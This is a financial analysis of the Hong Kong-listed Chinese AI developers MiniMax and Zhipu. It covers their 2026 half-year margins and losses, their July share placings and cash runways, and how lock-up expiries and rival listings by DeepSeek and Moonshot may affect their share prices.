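| Adjusted loss | 138.7 | 293.0 | 260.7 | 292.3 |

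MiniMax's platform figure includes some other business services. The rest of its revenue, US$42.6 million, came from consumer products, whose sales doubled. Most of Zhipu's remaining revenue came from models and agents installed on customers' own machines, and those sales fell by a fifth.

Both companies' total losses shrank because the accounting charge on early investors' shares almost disappeared after the listings. Headlines such as Mo and Baptista's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* reported the smaller losses, but MiniMax's adjusted loss more than doubled.

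Zhipu's adjusted loss rose only 12%, partly because of gains unrelated to selling its models. It booked 144 million yuan as its share of the profits of companies it partly owns, and 50 million yuan from a rise in the value of its financial investments. Without these two items in either year, the loss would have grown by about 22%.

Relative to their size, both companies were closer to profit than before. Zhipu spent US$2.23 on research for each dollar of revenue, down from US$8.35 a year earlier, and MiniMax spent US$2.55, down from US$4.09. But the amount each company needed to raise every month was still growing.

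### Why MiniMax's margin fell as its sales grew

MiniMax's gross margin in the first half of 2026 was 17.9%, higher than a year earlier but much lower than in late 2025. Subtracting first-half figures from full-year figures gives a margin of about 34% for the second half of 2025. *MiniMax破发，中国AI追赶美国最难的一关出现了* (王戴明, 2026) puts the fourth-quarter margin at 29.7%. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, revenue rose by US$68 million, but gross profit rose by less than US$5 million.

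MiniMax's shift toward business sales should have raised its overall margin. In the first nine months of 2025, its margin was about 70% on sales to businesses and 4.7% on consumer products. If those margins had held, the overall margin would have risen to 46%. If consumer products still earned 4.7%, the margin on business sales must have fallen to about 25%.

The halving of M3's price can explain only a little, though 王戴明 points to it in naming the price war as a main cause. M3 was on sale for only the last month of the period and cost customers the same as the previous model. MiniMax had also switched its subscription from counting requests to counting tokens, and it gave users extra allowances after they complained of a hidden price increase. Those allowances used computing power without bringing in revenue, but they also came late in the half.

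A more likely explanation is that most of the new business was text for programming and agents, which MiniMax had sold cheaply from the start. Li Di, founder of the AI company Nextie, said in *透视大模型双雄中报：盈利拐点尚远* (魏蔚, 2026) that an ordinary internet app can serve its ten-millionth user at almost no extra cost, whereas every additional token takes computing power and electricity. Li compared selling API access to renting out cloud servers. A company in that business can grow quickly without improving its margin, unless it makes each token cheaper to produce.

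### Why Zhipu's margin halved

Zhipu's margin, by contrast, fell mostly because its sales shifted from installed systems to its lower-margin API. Installed systems shrank from 85% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 13% a year later. Over the same period, the API business went from a very small gross loss to a gross margin of 24.6%. The gross margin on installed systems fell from 59.1% to 37.9%, but even if it hadn't, Zhipu's overall margin would have dropped to about 29%. The shift was good for shareholders, since total gross profit more than doubled.

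Zhipu also reported that its average API price had risen 101% since the start of the year and that the cost of producing a token had fallen 80%. Applied to the whole API business, which had an 18.9% margin in 2025, those changes would raise the margin to about 92%, but the reported margin was 24.6%. Part of the gap is due to timing, because the price figure runs to late August and the accounts end in June. The cost figure also probably describes Zhipu's most efficient systems, and Zhipu's coding subscriptions charge a fixed fee regardless of how much the customer costs to serve. If the claims hold more widely, Zhipu's margin should rise sharply in the second half.

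### What the revenue claims imply

Yan Junjie told investors on MiniMax's results call that ARR had passed US$800 million in August. He also said revenue rose 81.8% from the first quarter to the second, which means MiniMax took in about US$75 million between April and June, or US$25 million a month. An ARR of US$800 million requires US$67 million a month, so monthly revenue would have had to reach 2.7 times the second-quarter average by August.

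That is possible, since MiniMax processed 20 times as many tokens in July as in January, but August is only one month. The second-half results will be a good test. If monthly revenue stayed at the August level, it would add up to US$333 million in the last five months of the year alone, nearly three times the first-half total.

Zhipu's accounts cast doubt on the July rumour that its ARR had reached US$1 billion. Its March ARR of 1.7 billion yuan implies revenue of about 142 million yuan that month. Even if the API business had earned nothing in January and February, it could have averaged no more than 228 million yuan a month in the second quarter. That is an ARR of about US$410 million, so the rumour could be true only if ARR had risen very steeply within a few weeks.

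### How much revenue would they need to break even?

A company breaks even when its gross profit covers its other costs. To avoid an adjusted loss for the half year, MiniMax would have needed a gross profit of US$314 million instead of US$21 million, and Zhipu about US$330 million instead of US$37 million. The next table shows the annual revenue each company would need to break even at different gross margins, assuming that research and other costs stop growing.

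| Gross margin | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| As in the first half of 2026 | US$3.5 billion | US$2.5 billion |
| 40% | US$1.6 billion | US$1.6 billion |
| 65% | US$1.0 billion | US$1.0 billion |

Gross margin matters as much as growth. At a 65% margin, MiniMax's claimed August ARR would bring the company most of the way to break-even. At 17.9%, US$800 million of revenue would leave a gross profit of US$143 million, less than a quarter of what it would need to break even for the year. Research costs were still rising, by 139% in a year at MiniMax and 34% at Zhipu.

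Both before and after M3's price announcement, JPMorgan forecast that MiniMax would not break even until after 2028. The bank first expected the loss to be shrinking by 2028, but in June it forecast that the loss would still be growing. The half-year results were worse than even the new forecast, as MiniMax lost 68% of the US$432 million predicted for all of 2026 in six months.

### The July fundraisings

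Both companies sold new shares within days of their first lock-ups expiring. Zhipu needed the money more urgently. By 30 June it had spent 93% of the proceeds of its January offering, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026). It held 3.99 billion yuan of cash, enough to cover a year of adjusted losses, and owed banks 2.22 billion yuan.

On 9 July Zhipu agreed to place 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, 13% below the previous close and at the bottom of the HK$1,588 to HK$1,698 range reported by 鲍. The sale brought in HK$31.4 billion after costs, more than six times the net proceeds of its January offering. The new shares made up only 4.25% of the enlarged company. At the price of 22 October, Zhipu would have had to sell about 68 million shares, or 13% of the company, to raise as much. The high share price in early July therefore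 benefited the business and the shareholders who stayed.

MiniMax announced its own fundraising the next day. It placed 35.6 million shares at HK$268, about 10% below the previous close, and raised HK$9.4 billion after costs. The placement diluted existing shareholders by 10.2%, more than twice the dilution at Zhipu.

MiniMax also borrowed HK$6.5 billion through convertible bonds, which pay no interest and are due in July 2027. Holders can take shares at HK$335 each instead of repayment, and if they all did, MiniMax would issue another 19.4 million shares. But at the early December price of about HK$175, they would lose almost half their money by converting. Unless the shares nearly double by July, MiniMax will have to repay the HK$6.5 billion, so the bonds are more like a one-year loan than permanent funding.

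金融界's *1个智谱≈8个Minimax，港股“AI大模型双雄”面临解禁大考！* (2026) reported that more than a hundred institutions took part in the placing and that orders came to seven times the amount on offer. The shares still fell 9.7% on the day of the announcement, to just above the placing price, and another 17% on the next trading day, Monday 13 July, to HK$222.80. This put the shares 17% below the price the buyers had agreed to pay, before the sale closed on the 14th.

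Zhipu's shares rose on the day of its placing and then fell 19% on 10 July, to HK$1,640. By the close on 16 July, the day before Kimi K3 came out, they were below the placing price. Investors who bought in the two placings and held until 22 October lost about US$2.8 billion on Zhipu and US$0.5 billion on MiniMax. These losses total nearly three times what the companies had raised in January.

### How long the money lasts

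The adjusted loss is a convenient measure of how fast a company uses money, but it leaves out equipment spending and advance payments. The next table therefore also uses an estimate of actual cash outflow, which is the money each company raised in the first half minus the increase in its cash.

| | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Raised in July, after costs | US$2.0 billion | US$4.0 billion |
| Adjusted loss per month | US$49 million | US$49 million |
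| Months of adjusted losses covered | 41 | 82 |
| Estimated cash outflow per month | US$73 million | US$99 million |
| Months of outflow covered | 28 | 40 |

Zhipu's outflow may be overstated, because some of the cash could have gone into deposits or investments that it still owns. MiniMax's figure is more reliable. Its prepayments and similar assets grew from US$17 million to US$266 million in six months, and its equipment grew from under US$2 million to US$75 million. The placing, without the bonds, covers 25 months of its adjusted losses.

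These periods are based on spending staying at its early 2026 level, which neither company planned. Zhipu told investors it expected to use all the placing money by the end of 2027. That comes to about 1.5 billion yuan a month, nearly five times the rate of its adjusted loss in the first half, although the plan also covers acquisitions and loan repayments.

MiniMax had about US$3.3 billion, including the July money. As a rough estimate, it will have about US$1.1 billion left at the end of 2028 if the second half of 2026 costs as much as the first and its losses in 2027 and 2028 match JPMorgan's forecasts. Repaying the convertible bonds would reduce that to about US$300 million. MiniMax was in no danger of running out of money soon, but it will probably have to raise more before it makes a profit.

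### What the founders promised

Yan Junjie wrote to MiniMax's staff on 10 July, after the shares had fallen 18% in a day. He said he would take no pay until the company achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Over four years, he would also give shares equal to 4% of the company to long-serving colleagues and put another 1% into a fund for open-source developers. The shares come from his own holding, so other shareholders are not diluted.

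The share gift could help MiniMax keep its researchers, whose existing shares had lost most of their value. Giving up his salary makes almost no difference to the accounts. All 568 employees cost US$68.9 million in the first half, including share awards, while research cost more than four times that.

Tang Jie's letter to Zhipu's staff followed on Saturday 11 July. *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) reported that the company would spend the next two years on frontier research and "would not pursue short-term monetisation from AI applications". Tang described the goal as AI that brings together all human intelligence.

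The wording covers only applications, and Zhipu kept selling API access and opened its coding subscription to all users in August. Investors could still easily read it as a decision to put off profit. They showed no sign of worry on the following Monday, when Zhipu's shares closed almost flat while MiniMax and many other Chinese AI shares fell heavily. The buyers in Zhipu's placing had committed two days before Tang sent the letter, although Zhipu had listed research as the first use of their money.

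### Do Chinese customers pay too little?

王戴明 cites a comparison by the research firm Rhodium Group. Between March and August 2026, seven Chinese developers (Alibaba, ByteDance, Kuaishou, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax) had a combined ARR of about US$10.7 billion from their models, while OpenAI and Anthropic together had more than US$100 billion. Rhodium estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 65%, against 26% for Zhipu and 18% for MiniMax.

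The American total combines revenue counted in two different ways. When customers buy tokens through a cloud company, OpenAI counts only its share of the price as revenue, while Anthropic counts the full price, as Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains. Correcting for this would change the total, but hardly enough to close the ninefold gap.

王戴明 attributes the gap to differences in customers. Many American buyers of AI are software and financial companies, which earn a lot and can use it in their main work. Chinese buyers are more often manufacturers and wholesalers, which use it for office tasks and watch the price closely. As evidence, he notes that listed Chinese software companies kept only about 0.2% of their revenue as profit in the first half of 2024. The Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money* adds that customers abroad are used to paying for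 subscriptions and API access, while Chinese developers often attract users with free or very cheap services.

This probably helps explain why Chinese developers have less revenue. It is a poor explanation for MiniMax's margin, because customers outside mainland China supplied 61% of its revenue. Even if MiniMax made no gross profit on its mainland sales, its margin on foreign sales would be 29%, less than half of Anthropic's. The foreign margin could be higher only if MiniMax made a gross loss on its mainland sales. MiniMax made a low margin on foreign sales too, most likely because it had to charge foreign customers much less than the leading American developers did.

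Zhipu's results don't fit the explanation well either, since its customers used far more tokens while its average price doubled. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, instead links weak profits in China to publishing open models and hoping for revenue later. That applies to foreign and Chinese customers alike, so it fits MiniMax's figures better. BOFIT also reports that Chinese models processed about 140 trillion tokens a day in March, so low use was clearly not the reason for low revenue.

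### How US chip rules affect costs

American export controls keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, so Chinese developers either use domestic chips or rent foreign ones in data centres abroad. Zhipu has gone furthest in using domestic chips and serves customers from a cluster of more than 100,000 of them. The chips' main weakness is memory, which makes very long requests hard to handle. Zhipu's engineers rewrote the software that runs the models and tripled the system's performance. The company reported that the chips now offer about the same value for money as mainstream imported ones for programming work.

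That claim covers running models for customers. Training new ones is the larger expense, and the US rules affecting it became stricter in November. A rule that took effect on the 19th requires licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Developers who lose access to these chips will have to compete for the remaining capacity, or train on less efficient chips and wait longer for each model. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely.

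MiniMax has little room for higher costs. It attributed the rise in research spending mainly to renting cloud computing for training. Even if its entire payroll counted as research, at least US$228 million of research spending went on things other than staff. If most of this was computing, a 10% rise in rental prices would add about US$20 million to a half-year loss, roughly as much as the company's gross profit. The rule came too late to cause any of the US$150 billion fall, though investors may have expected tighter controls before then.

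### Did the losses bring the shares down?

Investors knew about the heavy losses before the listings. In April, after Zhipu reported a loss of 4.7 billion yuan for 2025, its shares were more than 570% above their offer price, and Fortune (2026) wrote that investors didn't seem to mind. The half-year results even lifted both companies' shares. MiniMax was up 3.6% at midday on 27 August, at HK$314, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026). Zhipu was up 2.9% at midday on 1 September, at HK$1,230, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026).

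If investors want a return of 12% a year, profits that arrive two years late are worth about 20% less today. Both shares fell by more than 80% from their highest closes, so a delay of that length would explain only a small part of the fall. If profit expectations account for most of it, investors must have concluded that the eventual profits would be much smaller or might never come.

Low gross margins were a reason to think profit was further away, because a company that keeps 18 or 26 cents of each dollar of revenue has little protection when rivals cut prices. Between the results and 22 October, MiniMax's shares fell another 49% and Zhipu's fell 63%. Neither company published new accounts in that time, but OpenAI and DeepSeek both cut their prices again.

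## How much stock do the lock-up expiries release, and does that push prices down?

The end of a lock-up allows more people to sell but doesn't change the company's revenue or costs. It could still matter a great deal for MiniMax and Zhipu, because until July 2026 investors could trade only about 4% or 5% of the companies' shares.

### Who could not sell, and until when

Cornerstone investors in both companies agreed by contract to keep their shares for six months. The rules for earlier shareholders depended on where the company was incorporated. Zhipu is a mainland Chinese company, and China's Company Law bars pre-listing shareholders from selling for a year after the listing. MiniMax is a Cayman Islands company, so that law doesn't apply, and most of its early investors had only six-month contractual lock-ups. This legal difference is the main reason the July expiries released so much more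 stock in MiniMax than in Zhipu, so the larger release doesn't show that MiniMax's early investors were keener to sell.

MiniMax also had to follow Chapter 18C of the Hong Kong listing rules, which covers young technology companies. It stops founders and key executives from selling shares for a year, and certain early institutional backers for six months. Both periods double if the company's annual revenue is below HK$250 million. MiniMax's 2024 revenue of US$30.5 million was just below that threshold, but its 2025 revenue was well above it. MiniMax's announcement of 13 March 2026, *The Stock Exchange's Approval of the Company as a Commercial Company*, therefore gave earlier dates for the lock-ups to end. The Chapter 18C lock-up on the games company miHoYo and the investment firm IDG, which together held 8.2% of MiniMax, ended in July 2026 instead of January 2027.

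The table shows the main releases. The January percentages include the new shares that both companies sold in July.

| First trading day | Company | Holders | Shares (million) | Share of company | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July 2026 | Zhipu | 11 cornerstone investors | 25.7 | 5.8% | Contract |
| 9 July 2026 | MiniMax | Cornerstone and most early investors | 146 to 153 | 46% to 49% | Contract, plus listing rules for miHoYo and IDG |
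| 8 January 2027 | Zhipu | Earlier holders, Hong Kong-listed shares | 178.3 | 38% | Chinese company law |
| 8 January 2027 | Zhipu | Earlier holders, unlisted shares | 224.5 | 48% | Chinese company law |
| 11 January 2027 | MiniMax | Founders and executives | 91.5 | 26% | Listing rules |

虎嗅 puts Zhipu's January 2027 release at 39.99% of the company. The one-year ban on transfers covered 91.5% at the listing, but that figure includes unlisted shares. Zhipu, which is listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology, reported 215.7 million Hong Kong-listed shares at the end of January 2026. Of these, 37.4 million were sold in the basic offering. The other 178.3 million belonged to earlier holders and made up 39.99% of the company before the July placing. The remaining 224.5 million shares are unlisted. Their owners can transfer them privately from January 2027, but can't sell them on the Hong Kong exchange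 until Zhipu gets clearance to convert them.

### How many MiniMax shares came free in July?

Estimates of MiniMax's July release ranged from 34% to 65%. The lowest comes from 鞭牛士's *智谱和MiniMax大跌超8%* (2026). The two highest come from the banks CICC and HSBC, both cited in 第一财经's *港股“AI双雄”剧烈震荡，解禁期大考在即* (2026). We can work out which shares most of the estimates include from MiniMax's March announcement. The company then had 313.6 million shares, of which 232.5 million were Class A shares, which trade on the exchange. The rest were the founders' Class B shares, which carry ten votes each.

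| Estimate | Published or cited by | Shares (million) | What it appears to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.25% | 鞭牛士 | 107 | Only part of the release |
| 44.85% | 虎嗅 | 141 | Cornerstone and early investors |
| 46.4% | 财联社 | 146 | Cornerstone and early investors |
| 48.9% | 金融界 | 153 | Cornerstone and early investors |
| 63% (CICC) | 第一财经 | 146 | The same 146 million, divided by Class A shares only |
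| 65% (HSBC) | 第一财经 | 205 | Everything except the free float and the executives' shares |

CICC's figure is high because it excludes the founders' Class B shares from the total. Its similar calculation for Zhipu gave 11.6%, about twice the release's 5.8% share of the whole company. HSBC seems to have assumed that everyone except the founders and executives could sell in July. Subtracting the 5.4% free float and the executives' 29.2% from 100% leaves 65.4%, almost exactly HSBC's estimate.

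The gap between 46.4% and 48.9% equals IDG's 2.5% stake, so one count may have left IDG out. The 34.25% figure is lower by about the size of Alibaba's stake, so it may have left Alibaba out. Alibaba owned 13.7% of MiniMax before the listing, according to Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*, or about 12% afterwards. Either match could be a coincidence. But 鞭牛士 also gave only 12 million shares for Zhipu's release, which is the allocation of Zhipu's largest cornerstone investor, so its figures are probably incomplete for both companies. The best estimate for MiniMax is 46% to 49%.

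### Did more MiniMax shares come free in October?

MiniMax's March announcement lists lock-up expiry dates only in July and January, so no shares locked up under the listing rules were released in October. But the rules don't cover every shareholder. Subtracting the free float, the July release and the executives' holdings from the total leaves 52 million to 60 million shares, or 17% to 19% of the company. MiniMax had reserved about 15.5 million of these for employees' share options. The rest probably belonged to early investors who had agreed to longer lock-ups. miHoYo and IDG, for instance, gave voluntary undertakings beyond what the rules required.

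Some of those agreements could have ended in October, nine months after the listing. Even if all of them had, the number of tradable shares would have grown by less than a third, compared with almost tenfold in July. Expiries in October would also explain the autumn fall poorly, because none of Zhipu's lock-ups were due to end that month, yet its shares fell further than MiniMax's between the half-year results and 22 October.

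### Why a date that everyone knows can still move the price

Investors had known the main July dates for months. If they had been sure that MiniMax's shares would fall 18% on 9 July, shareholders would have sold on 8 July or earlier, and the price would have dropped then instead.

Investors didn't know how many holders would sell. Suppose a share will be worth HK$400 if most early investors keep their stock and HK$300 if most sell, and that both outcomes are equally likely. It should then trade at about HK$350 beforehand. When the lock-up ends, the price will rise or fall by about 14%, even though investors had already taken the date into account. A large fall at one company may therefore only mean that more holders sold than investors had expected. To find out whether lock-up expiries predictably push prices down, researchers have to average the results of many companies.

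There are good reasons to expect the average to be negative. There may be too few optimists to buy a large new supply of shares at the old price. Short sellers could push the price down in advance, and the borrowing fee alone wouldn't stop them. In May, borrowing MiniMax shares cost 39% a year, or 0.75% a week, far less than a short seller could make from an 18% fall. But few shares were left to borrow, at least at Zhipu.

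The end of a lock-up eases that shortage even if every early investor keeps their shares. A holder who promises to keep a stake can still lend it to a short seller, who sells it on the market.

Index funds offset some of the selling by early investors. The Hang Seng Tech Index gives a company more weight as its free float grows, so funds that track the index have to buy more of its shares. The broker Huatai Securities, cited by 第一财经, expected this to bring new money into both stocks after July. But index funds buy only a small part of a large release, and may do so weeks after the early investors start selling.

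### What happened after other lock-ups

The best-known study is Field and Hanka's *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001). They examined 1,948 lock-up agreements, most lasting 180 days, at American companies that listed between 1988 and 1997. Over the three days around the expiry, the shares did 1.5% worse on average than expected from the market's movement. Average trading volume rose by 40% and stayed higher.

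The fall was much larger at companies with venture capital backing, and venture capital firms sold more aggressively than executives and other shareholders did. Field and Hanka tested several explanations for the price drop and found some support for a few, but none explained it completely. Most investors couldn't profit from a 1.5% fall after paying to borrow and trade the shares, which helps explain why the pattern persisted.

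虎嗅 reports that Hong Kong technology shares whose lock-ups ended between 2022 and 2025 fell by about 4% on average in the three months after expiry, and by about 7% in six months. Shares that had risen sharply since their listing tended to fall more. These averages seem to include movements of the whole market, so they are weaker evidence about lock-ups than the American study.

MiniMax's lock-up expiry had features that should make a price fall worse. The released shares included those of venture capital firms such as Sequoia, Hillhouse and IDG, whose funds have to return money to their own investors by a set date. CICC estimated that such financial investors held more than a third of the released shares. They had paid between US$1.69 and US$15.14 a share, or HK$13 to HK$119, so even the last to invest had tripled their money by 8 July. Zhipu's released shares all belonged to cornerstone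 investors, the largest of which had state backing, according to 第一财经.

Still, MiniMax's fall on 9 July was 12 times the American average. A typical lock-up effect can explain only a small part of it.

### Zhipu and MiniMax in July

The two expiries resemble a natural experiment, since similar companies released very different proportions of their shares one day apart. The table shows each company's price changes from its last close before the release. The size of MiniMax's release is based on the count of 153 million shares.

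| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Share of company released | 5.8% | 48.9% |
| Value of released shares | HK$41 billion | HK$56 billion |
| Free float before and after | 3.9% → 9.7% | 5.4% → 51.9% |
| Price change on the day | +13% | −18% |
| Price change by 16 July | −4% | −29% |
| Price change by 17 August | −25% | −8% |
| Price change by 22 October | −71% | −56% |

(Reports differ on how much Zhipu's free float grew. 财新网's *智谱基石解禁首日涨13% 近七成解禁股份对应投资者表态长期持有* (2026) says it became 3.2 times as large, while 财联社's figures give about 2.5 times. The lower number includes the extra shares that the underwriters sold in January, so it is the better one.)

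Chan (2026), in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*, put the combined value of the two releases at US$11.5 billion and described them as the start of a record wave of expiries in Hong Kong. MiniMax's release was worth only about a third more than Zhipu's, because Zhipu's shares were so much more expensive. But MiniMax's whole market value was about a sixth of Zhipu's, at HK$114 billion compared with HK$718 billion, and investors usually have less money available to buy shares in a smaller company.

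Zhipu's trading on 8 July fits the idea that investors had feared worse. According to 鲍, the shares opened 2.9% lower and were down nearly 10% at one point, then rose as much as 19% to HK$1,918 and closed up 13%. Short sellers who had bet on heavy selling may have bought shares back when it didn't come, although there are no figures to confirm this.

MiniMax's shares went the other way. They were still up 3.75% around midday, according to 财联社, but dropped by about a fifth in the afternoon. Hsiao (2026), in *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure*, blamed fresh selling after the expiry. This is the most likely explanation, but Zhipu had announced a share placing that morning, and investors could easily have guessed that MiniMax would also raise money, as it did before trading opened the next day. The fall of nearly 10% on 10 July is even harder to blame on the lock-up, because MiniMax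 was offering new shares at about 10% below the last price.

MiniMax's fall on 9 July erased about HK$20 billion (US$2.6 billion) of market value, less than 2% of the two companies' US$150 billion loss. Including all of its losses up to 16 July raises this to about US$4.3 billion, or 3%. MiniMax had recovered some of that loss by 17 August, when its shares were only 8% below their price before the lock-up expired, even though all the extra shares were still on the market. DeepSeek's price rise had helped, but a permanent fall caused by the larger supply should have been more visible.

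By 22 October Zhipu had fallen further than MiniMax, although its lock-up expiries had released a much smaller part of its stock. If the expiries had been the main cause of the later fall, MiniMax should have fallen further.

The expiries may have pushed prices down more before July. Both companies lost about half their value in the two weeks to 12 June, and Caixin linked this to the approaching dates. The Hang Seng Tech Index fell only 8.4% over the month before, so most of the slide was specific to companies like these. But Zhipu's shares then more than doubled in ten days, even though the expiry was getting closer and the number of shares due for release hadn't changed. Fear of the expiry therefore either caused little of Zhipu's June slide or faded very quickly. It's a more plausible cause at MiniMax, where nearly half the stock was about to be released and the shares recovered only part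 of their loss.

Trading in both shares surged on the expiry days and then quickly dropped, which 财联社 took as a sign that the heaviest selling was over. That may have been true of selling by early investors. But its report, published on the afternoon of 17 July, was too quick to conclude that sentiment towards both shares had probably bottomed out and that Hong Kong technology shares had little room left to fall. Zhipu fell 28% that same day, after Kimi K3 came out.

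### Did the early investors keep their promises?

Shortly before their lock-ups expired, holders in both companies promised to keep their shares. On 7 July, investors with nearly 70% of Zhipu's cornerstone shares said they would keep holding them, according to 新京报's *解禁日临近，智谱获近七成基石投资者表态长期持有* (2026). They included JSC International Investment Fund, whose main backers are Beijing state funds, and the investment firms WT Asset Management and Optimas Capital. Some added that any future sales would be orderly, so they had not ruled out selling.

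MiniMax told reporters the next day that more than 80% of its early and cornerstone investors would keep their shares. 证券时报's *MiniMax解禁前夕 超八成Pre IPO及基石股东表态长期持有* names Alibaba, miHoYo, IDG and the investment firm Boyu among them. The article doesn't make clear whether the 80% is measured by number of investors or by shares held.

These promises were statements of intent with no end date and no penalty for breaking them. They also left very different amounts of stock for sale. The next table assumes that MiniMax's 80% refers to shares.

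| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Released shares without a promise | 7.7 million | 31 million |
| Free float before the release | 17 million | 17 million |
| Possible increase in the float | 45% | 180% |

Even if everyone kept their promises, MiniMax's other investors could have sold almost twice as many shares as were already available to trade. At Zhipu, the equivalent figure was less than half. The promises may therefore have reassured Zhipu's investors much more than MiniMax's, although a larger proportion of MiniMax's holders had made them.

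Outsiders can check only some of the promises. Hong Kong generally requires shareholders to disclose their dealings only if they hold at least 5% of a company's voting shares. Alibaba and miHoYo would have to report large sales of MiniMax stock, but most of the venture capital firms could sell without telling anyone.

金融界 reports that several early and cornerstone investors bought more MiniMax shares in the July placing. Spending money is a better sign of confidence than a promise, but it doesn't prove that they had kept their old shares. An investor could have sold on 9 July at around HK$300 or more and bought the same number back in the placing at HK$268.

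### What comes free in January 2027?

Zhipu's January release is much larger than its July one. The 178.3 million listed shares were worth about HK$82 billion (US$10.5 billion) at the 22 October price, twice the value of the July release. Zhipu's free float was about 63 million shares, or 13.5% of the company, including the shares sold in the July placing. It could reach 241 million shares in January, or 52%, about the same proportion as MiniMax had after its July release.

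MiniMax's January release is smaller relative to the shares investors can already trade. The company's founders and executives own 91.5 million shares, compared with a free float of about 206 million after the placing.

The time the market would need to absorb these shares depends on how many trade on a normal day. The table shows how many days of total trading each release equals at three assumed rates of daily turnover.

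| Part of the free float traded each day | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 283 days | 44 days |
| 3% | 94 days | 15 days |
| 5% | 57 days | 9 days |

If holders sold only a quarter of the released shares, these times would be a quarter as long. But the times are calculated as if the early holders did all the selling. If other investors account for half of all sales, the times double.

Zhipu shareholders whose lock-ups expire in January may also be more willing to sell than those released in July. 虎嗅 lists Meituan, Ant, Tencent, Sequoia, Hillhouse and the staff shareholding vehicles among the January group. Venture capital funds have a reason to sell so they can return money to their investors, and employees may want to turn part of their pay into cash. Chinese law limits directors and senior managers to selling a quarter of their shares each year while they hold office, but other early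 holders face no such limit.

MiniMax's founders have more reason to keep their shares. A Class B share loses its extra votes when a founder sells it, and directors must disclose every sale, so investors would notice quickly. However, Yan Junjie promised in July to give away shares worth 5% of the company, which will slowly pass stock to people who are freer to sell. The 4% meant for colleagues is about 14 million shares over four years, or 3.5 million a year if he spreads them evenly.

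MiniMax could also add to the supply by issuing new shares. In a late-August circular, *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026), it asked shareholders to renew its general permission to issue stock. Hong Kong's rules limit such a permission to 20% of the shares in issue, which would be about 70 million. The founders and executives own more than that, but a company that is losing money has a stronger reason to sell than they do.

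By early December, no group of holders had publicly promised to keep the shares due for release in January. The July promises came only a day before each release, so this isn't a bad sign in itself. But Zhipu would need a much broader promise this time. Holders of about 84% of the listed shares being released would have to agree to keep them to limit the possible increase in the float to 45%, as in July.

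## Why would listings by DeepSeek and Moonshot hurt MiniMax and Zhipu?

DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the strongest Chinese model developers, are both reported to be planning listings around early 2027. These could add to the new supply from shares that become free to trade in January. In October 商业周刊 named the listings as a threat to MiniMax and Zhipu.

### What is known about the planned listings

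Moonshot is further along in the listing process than DeepSeek. On 2 September, 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* reported that the company had applied that week to list on the Hong Kong exchange. Moonshot declined to comment, and the application is confidential. In October, JRJ relayed a Bloomberg report citing an unnamed person, who said Moonshot had finished its last private funding round at a valuation of about US$50 billion. The person said it planned to list in the first quarter of 2027 and raise up to US$5 billion, with Bank of America coordinating the sale.

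Moonshot had to change its corporate structure before listing. It had used an offshore entity to raise dollars from foreign investors, and it was bringing in state-backed investors, hoping to win regulators' approval, according to a Financial Times report cited by 杨 (2026), in *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构*. Osawa, in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, links the overhaul to new demands from Chinese regulators. In a separate legal dispute, some shareholders accused chief executive Yang Zhilin and technology chief Zhang Yutao of enriching themselves improperly when they founded the company. The two sides were discussing a settlement in October, according to 李 (2026), in *月之暗面高層與股東商討和解涉IPO*.

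DeepSeek's listing plans are known only from unnamed sources. In mid-July, 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* relayed foreign press reports that the company aimed to finish its accounts by the end of December, apply soon afterwards and list in mainland China in 2027. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report of 22 October that DeepSeek was speeding up preparations for a possible Shanghai listing early in 2027. That timing would leave regulators a few months at most to review an application.

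The evidence is better for DeepSeek's private fundraising, which the Journal put at US$15 billion. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) cites company registration records showing that the new investors held 17.3% of DeepSeek, and gives a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan (US$91.7 billion). At that valuation, the stake would be worth about US$16 billion, close to the Journal's figure.

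Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading American developers, may also sell shares. On 10 November Anthropic filed an amended S-1, the document in which a company describes its business and risks before offering shares to the American public. Companies usually revise it several times before trading starts. OpenAI's plans are less certain, though Reuters reported in October 2025 that the company was considering filing in the second half of 2026, at a valuation of up to US$1 trillion.

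The table uses mid-2026 valuations from 虎嗅 for the American companies.

| Company | Exchange | Expected date | Latest valuation | Evidence for the listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Hong Kong | First quarter of 2027 | About US$50 billion | Press reports of a confidential application |
| DeepSeek | Shanghai | Early 2027 | US$92 billion | Press reports of preparations |
| Anthropic | United States | – | US$965 billion | Public filing |
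| OpenAI | United States | – | US$852 billion | Press reports |

### Selling one share to buy another

A fund that has set aside a fixed amount for Chinese AI developers will probably sell some MiniMax or Zhipu shares to buy Moonshot shares. Investors who expect these sales may sell first, so a planned listing can lower prices months in advance.

Moonshot's US$5 billion offering would equal 63% of the combined value of MiniMax's and Zhipu's tradable shares, which were worth about US$7.9 billion at the prices of 22 October. If buyers raised a fifth of the money by selling those shares, they would have to sell about an eighth of them. The offering could also come within weeks of Zhipu's large lock-up expiry on 8 January.

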